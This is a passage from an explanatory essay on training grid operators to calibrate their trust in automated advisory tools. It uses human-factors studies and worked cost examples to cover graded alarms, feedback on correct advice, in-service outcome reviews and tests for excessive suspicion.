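A tool can also show operators roughly how much to trust each output. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which engineers usually have, are the least helpful figures for this.

Du and colleagues gave each student one of three kinds of figure about the detector. Some learned how often it was right overall. Others learned its predictive values, which are how often its alerts were true (alarm precision) and how often its silences were correct. The rest learned what share of threats it caught and what share of safe photographs it correctly passed over. Only the predictive values directly show how likely a given alert is to be true. To work that out from the third kind of figure, a person has to know how common threats are and apply Bayes' rule.

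The first number in each table cell is for the detector that was right 74% of the time, and the second is for the one that was right 90% of the time. The combined score is out of 15.

| What students learned | Silences left unchecked | Alerts acted on without checking | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall share correct | 47%, 80% | 32%, 58% | 10.6, 12.2 |
| Predictive values | 84%, 91% | 18%, 48% | 11.0, 12.2 |
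| Hit rate and correct-rejection rate | 38%, 60% | 33%, 55% | 9.9, 11.4 |

Students given predictive values relied on the detector's silence far more than the others did, and those given hit rates had significantly lower combined scores than either of the other groups. The groups detected threats about equally well, but the students given hit rates lost points on the joystick task, apparently because they kept leaving it to check for threats when the detector was silent, even though its silence was nearly always correct. The groups did not differ significantly in how they treated alerts or in trust, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the benefit.

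Du and colleagues judge the 84% to be close to ideal because that detector was correct 92% of the times it was silent. But matching one rate to the other would be probability matching, which is rarely the best policy, although these students did spend their time better than the others.

A training slide for the grid tool should state that "about 19 of every 100 warnings are true, and about 1 in 3,900 cases without a warning is an overload." Operators can use these figures much more easily than "catches 95% of overloads, with a false-alarm rate of 2%." The low share of true warnings could lead operators to ignore warnings, so the slide should also give the break-even rate of 2 true warnings in 100, at which a response is still worthwhile.

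Engineers can also design the tool to grade its alerts by certainty. In a simulated chemical plant, 60 people used either an ordinary alarm system or a graded one that divided the same alerts into "alarms", of which 88% were true, and less certain "warnings". When people could not check the alerts, those with the ordinary system acted on about two-thirds of them. Those with the graded system acted on 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions overall.

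The graded system did not necessarily lead people to deal with more real faults, though. By a rough calculation, about 29 alerts per 100 containers were true, and both groups acted on about 19 of them. The ordinary system's users also acted on about 26 false alerts, compared with about 13 for the graded system's users. The cry-wolf effect remained in the graded system but had shifted to the warnings.

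When people could check, those with ordinary alerts checked 92% of them, while those with graded alerts checked 92% of the warnings but only 37% of the alarms. Both groups then made equally few mistakes, and the people with graded alerts got more of their other work done.

A later experiment in the same simulated plant, without checks, tested an alarm system with four grades of warning. Ten of the 14 people who used it ignored most of the lowest-grade warnings, of which 18% were true. A simple alarm with a stricter threshold left the fewest faults uncorrected, although it missed more faults by design. About 69% of its alarms were true, and people followed them.

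Both kinds of mistake lost two points in these experiments, so ignoring a warning that was only 18% likely to be true was the right decision. It would be a very expensive one on the grid. Suppose the grid tool could mark 100 of its 493 overload warnings as "likely" and the other 393 as "possible", with 75 true warnings in the first group and 20 in the second. Only 5% of the "possible" warnings are true, but that is still above the 2% threshold:

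| Response to all 393 "possible" warnings | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | $19.6 million |
| Act on them at once | about $7.5 million |
| Check them first, if there is time | $393,000 |

Training should therefore teach operators what to do for each grade of warning. If they learn that "possible" means "check this", they can save effort on the likely warnings without assuming they may ignore the rest.

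Studies disagree about how much it helps to show people an AI system's confidence in its advice. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared how often people followed an AI system when it was right and when it was wrong. Showing its confidence levels significantly improved their use of it, while written explanations changed little. But Raees and Papangelis list showing an AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on how appropriately people used its advice. Du and colleagues mention a 2017 experiment with simulated sonar in which rings showing how likely a target was did not make people better at telling targets from noise. Showing a likelihood can help people divide their attention sensibly even if it does not help them see what the tool missed.

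### Runs of correct advisories, with feedback

Instructors can also offset the failures by showing trainees more correct advisories. In the example above, the trainees' estimate of the tool's reliability had fallen to 56%. They would need to see 43 correct advisories in a row to bring it back to 95%, which would take nearly 11 hours in the simulator at 15 minutes each.

Using the tool's service log would be much quicker. Trainees could read each logged advisory, decide whether to accept it, and then learn what happened. At a minute each, they could review 200 in an afternoon. If the tool is 99% reliable, about two of those would be wrong. The simulator sessions could then concentrate on failures, while trainees learned from the log how rare failures are. Experiments have yet to show that this combination works with operators, and reading a log is a weaker experience than watching a simulated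 blackout.

The runs will do little good unless trainees learn that the advice was correct. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people repeatedly discussed questions with an AI advisor. They adjusted to the quality of its advice only when they were explicitly told the right answers. Without that feedback, an advisor that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. These people were too slow to lose trust, which is the reverse of the problem here, but a trainee who rejects a correct diagnosis and never learns that it was correct lacks the same feedback.

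Instructors tend to dwell on the wrong advisories that trainees accepted, because those mistakes are dramatic. Correct advisories that trainees rejected need the same attention. For example, a trainee who dismissed a correct transformer diagnosis could see the repair crew spend two hours on the wrong equipment.

The order of the material probably matters too. The dissertation *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* (2006) found that people trusted an aid less, and thought it less reliable, when its errors were more recent. Wolfe's skin-lesion experiment showed that a block of cases with feedback shifts people's criterion in the next block. Both results support ending a course with a run at the real failure rate. The evidence on opening with a failure is mixed. Raees and Papangelis list a poor first impression among the influences that made people use AI advice less appropriately,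 but an early failure made the spacecraft students check more thoroughly and follow fewer wrong diagnoses.

Some trainees may need longer runs. In the 2006 dissertation, older adults adjusted to the automation's characteristics but took longer to do so.

### Reporting outcomes in service

A course ends before operators have seen much of the tool's ordinary performance, so their employer has to supply some of the feedback later. A monthly review could list the advisories that operators ignored and what happened next. This would address the hot stove effect, because operators would get feedback on advice they had stopped taking.

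Line records and repair reports would show what happened after operators ignored warnings or rejected diagnoses. For a rejected redispatch, engineers would have to simulate the tool's plan and compare its cost with the operator's, which takes time, and the result could be disputed.

A review has to report costs as well as how often operators were right, because the counts alone can mislead. Suppose operators ignored 200 overload warnings in a year and 10 of them were true. The operators were right 95% of the time and would probably conclude that their judgement was excellent. But ignoring the ten true warnings cost $9.8 million, while acting on all 200 would have wasted $3.8 million on the false ones. Checking all 200 would have cost $200,000, assuming the checks were quick enough.

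Operators tend to ignore warnings that look wrong, so a review of ignored warnings alone makes the tool seem worse than it is. The review should also include a random selection of accepted warnings for which engineers can establish the outcome.

Laboratory experiments give some reason to expect a review to work. Schuler's meta-analysis found that people more often acted on alerts without checking when more of the alerts were true, and more often left silences unchecked when more of the silences were correct. But in the laboratory the next alert usually comes within seconds, and a monthly list is much slower. If managers use the list to assign blame, operators may also start accepting everything to protect themselves.

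### Testing a course for too much suspicion

Whichever remedies a course uses, its instructors need to check whether it has made trainees too distrustful of the automation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* states that, in any test of how people use AI, catching errors "must be measured together with leaving correct output alone". Studies have not always done this. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 separately reported acceptance of wrong advice, but only 8 separately reported rejection of correct advice.

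Suppose two groups of trainees take the same test before training, after it and six months into service. Each test contains 20 wrong advisories and 100 correct ones. These results are invented:

| Group and time | Wrong advisories caught | Correct advisories rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups before training | 10 of 20 | 5 of 100 | 1.6 |
| Course A, after training | 16 of 20 | 6 of 100 | 2.4 |
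| Course B, after training | 16 of 20 | 30 of 100 | 1.4 |
| Course A, after six months | 15 of 20 | 5 of 100 | 2.3 |
| Course B, after six months | 12 of 20 | 10 of 100 | 1.5 |

If 2% of the tool's diagnoses are wrong in service, out of 1,000 diagnoses graduates of course A would reject about 59 correct ones and graduates of course B would reject about 294. Both groups would catch the same 16 errors.

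Only the third test shows that Course B's graduates lose most of their excess suspicion within six months, and with it most of their improvement in catching errors, because the suspicion had produced that improvement. Course A's graduates keep most of their improvement. To separate the effect of the course from that of six months' work with the tool, the company would also need to test operators who had not yet taken either course.

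The test needs many correct advisories. A trainee who rejects 6% of them has a 54% chance of rejecting none if shown only ten, so a short test could easily miss a moderate problem. The test should also withhold feedback until the end, because one advisory in six is wrong in this example, and trainees who learned the result of each decision might start to adjust to that rate.

Instructors also have to choose a denominator for the rate at which trainees reject correct advice. *From Text to Trust* divides these rejections by all the cases in which the AI was right. *Adjust for Trust* counts only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's, since it is easy to agree with advice that matches one's own view. If trainees had initially disagreed with 30 of the 100 correct advisories, course A's graduates would have rejected 6 of those 30, or 20%, and course B's would have rejected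 all 30. The narrower measure shows more clearly that course B's graduates no longer change their minds in response to the tool, but it requires trainees to commit to an answer before they see the advisory.

Checks belong in a separate column, with the time each took. The test should also include periods when the tool is silent, to reveal needless checking.

### When suspicion is the safer error

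An experienced instructor might object that a course should err towards making operators a little too suspicious rather than too trusting. An operator who wrongly rejects a recommendation leaves the grid as it was, with automatic protection still in place, but one who carries out a wrong switching order may cause an outage.

The objection is correct for some advisories. Suppose a tool recommends switching a line out of service. Doing so wrongly would cost $980,000, while rejecting a correct recommendation would cost $20,000 because the operator would have to use a more expensive alternative. These costs are the reverse of those in the overload example, so the operator should accept the recommendation without a check only if it is more than 98% likely to be right. A tool that is 98% reliable in the field only just reaches that level. For such advisories, a course should teach operators to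 be strongly suspicious and, preferably, to check the recommendation.

But leaving the grid alone is safe only if the grid is already safe. An overload warning means that it may not be, and then waiting is the risky choice. Even the $1,000 check becomes a poor choice if there is a one in ten chance that the line will trip before the check is finished. General suspicion makes operators slower to accept both the switching order and the overload warning.

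Aviation offers real cases in which a missing response was dangerous. Wickens and colleagues mention aircraft collisions partly attributed to the cry-wolf effect, although their own study of controllers found no sign of it. The restricted warning system at Guam is another example. Neither case involves training, but both suggest that distrust of warnings can lead to deaths as well as financial losses.

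Telling people to be suspicious may not even reduce their errors. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau had participants classify images with advice from an AI system. Those told to remain sceptical and review each piece of advice performed worse than those who were not. An instruction is milder than a week of simulated failures, and classifying images is very different from running a grid, but the result is evidence against assuming that extra suspicion is harmless.

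A course can prepare operators for both kinds of advisory by varying the stakes and the time available. Some scenarios should include a plausible switching order that a check shows to be wrong. Others should include a correct overload warning on a line that will trip before any check is complete, and the instructor should mark down trainees who phone to verify it.
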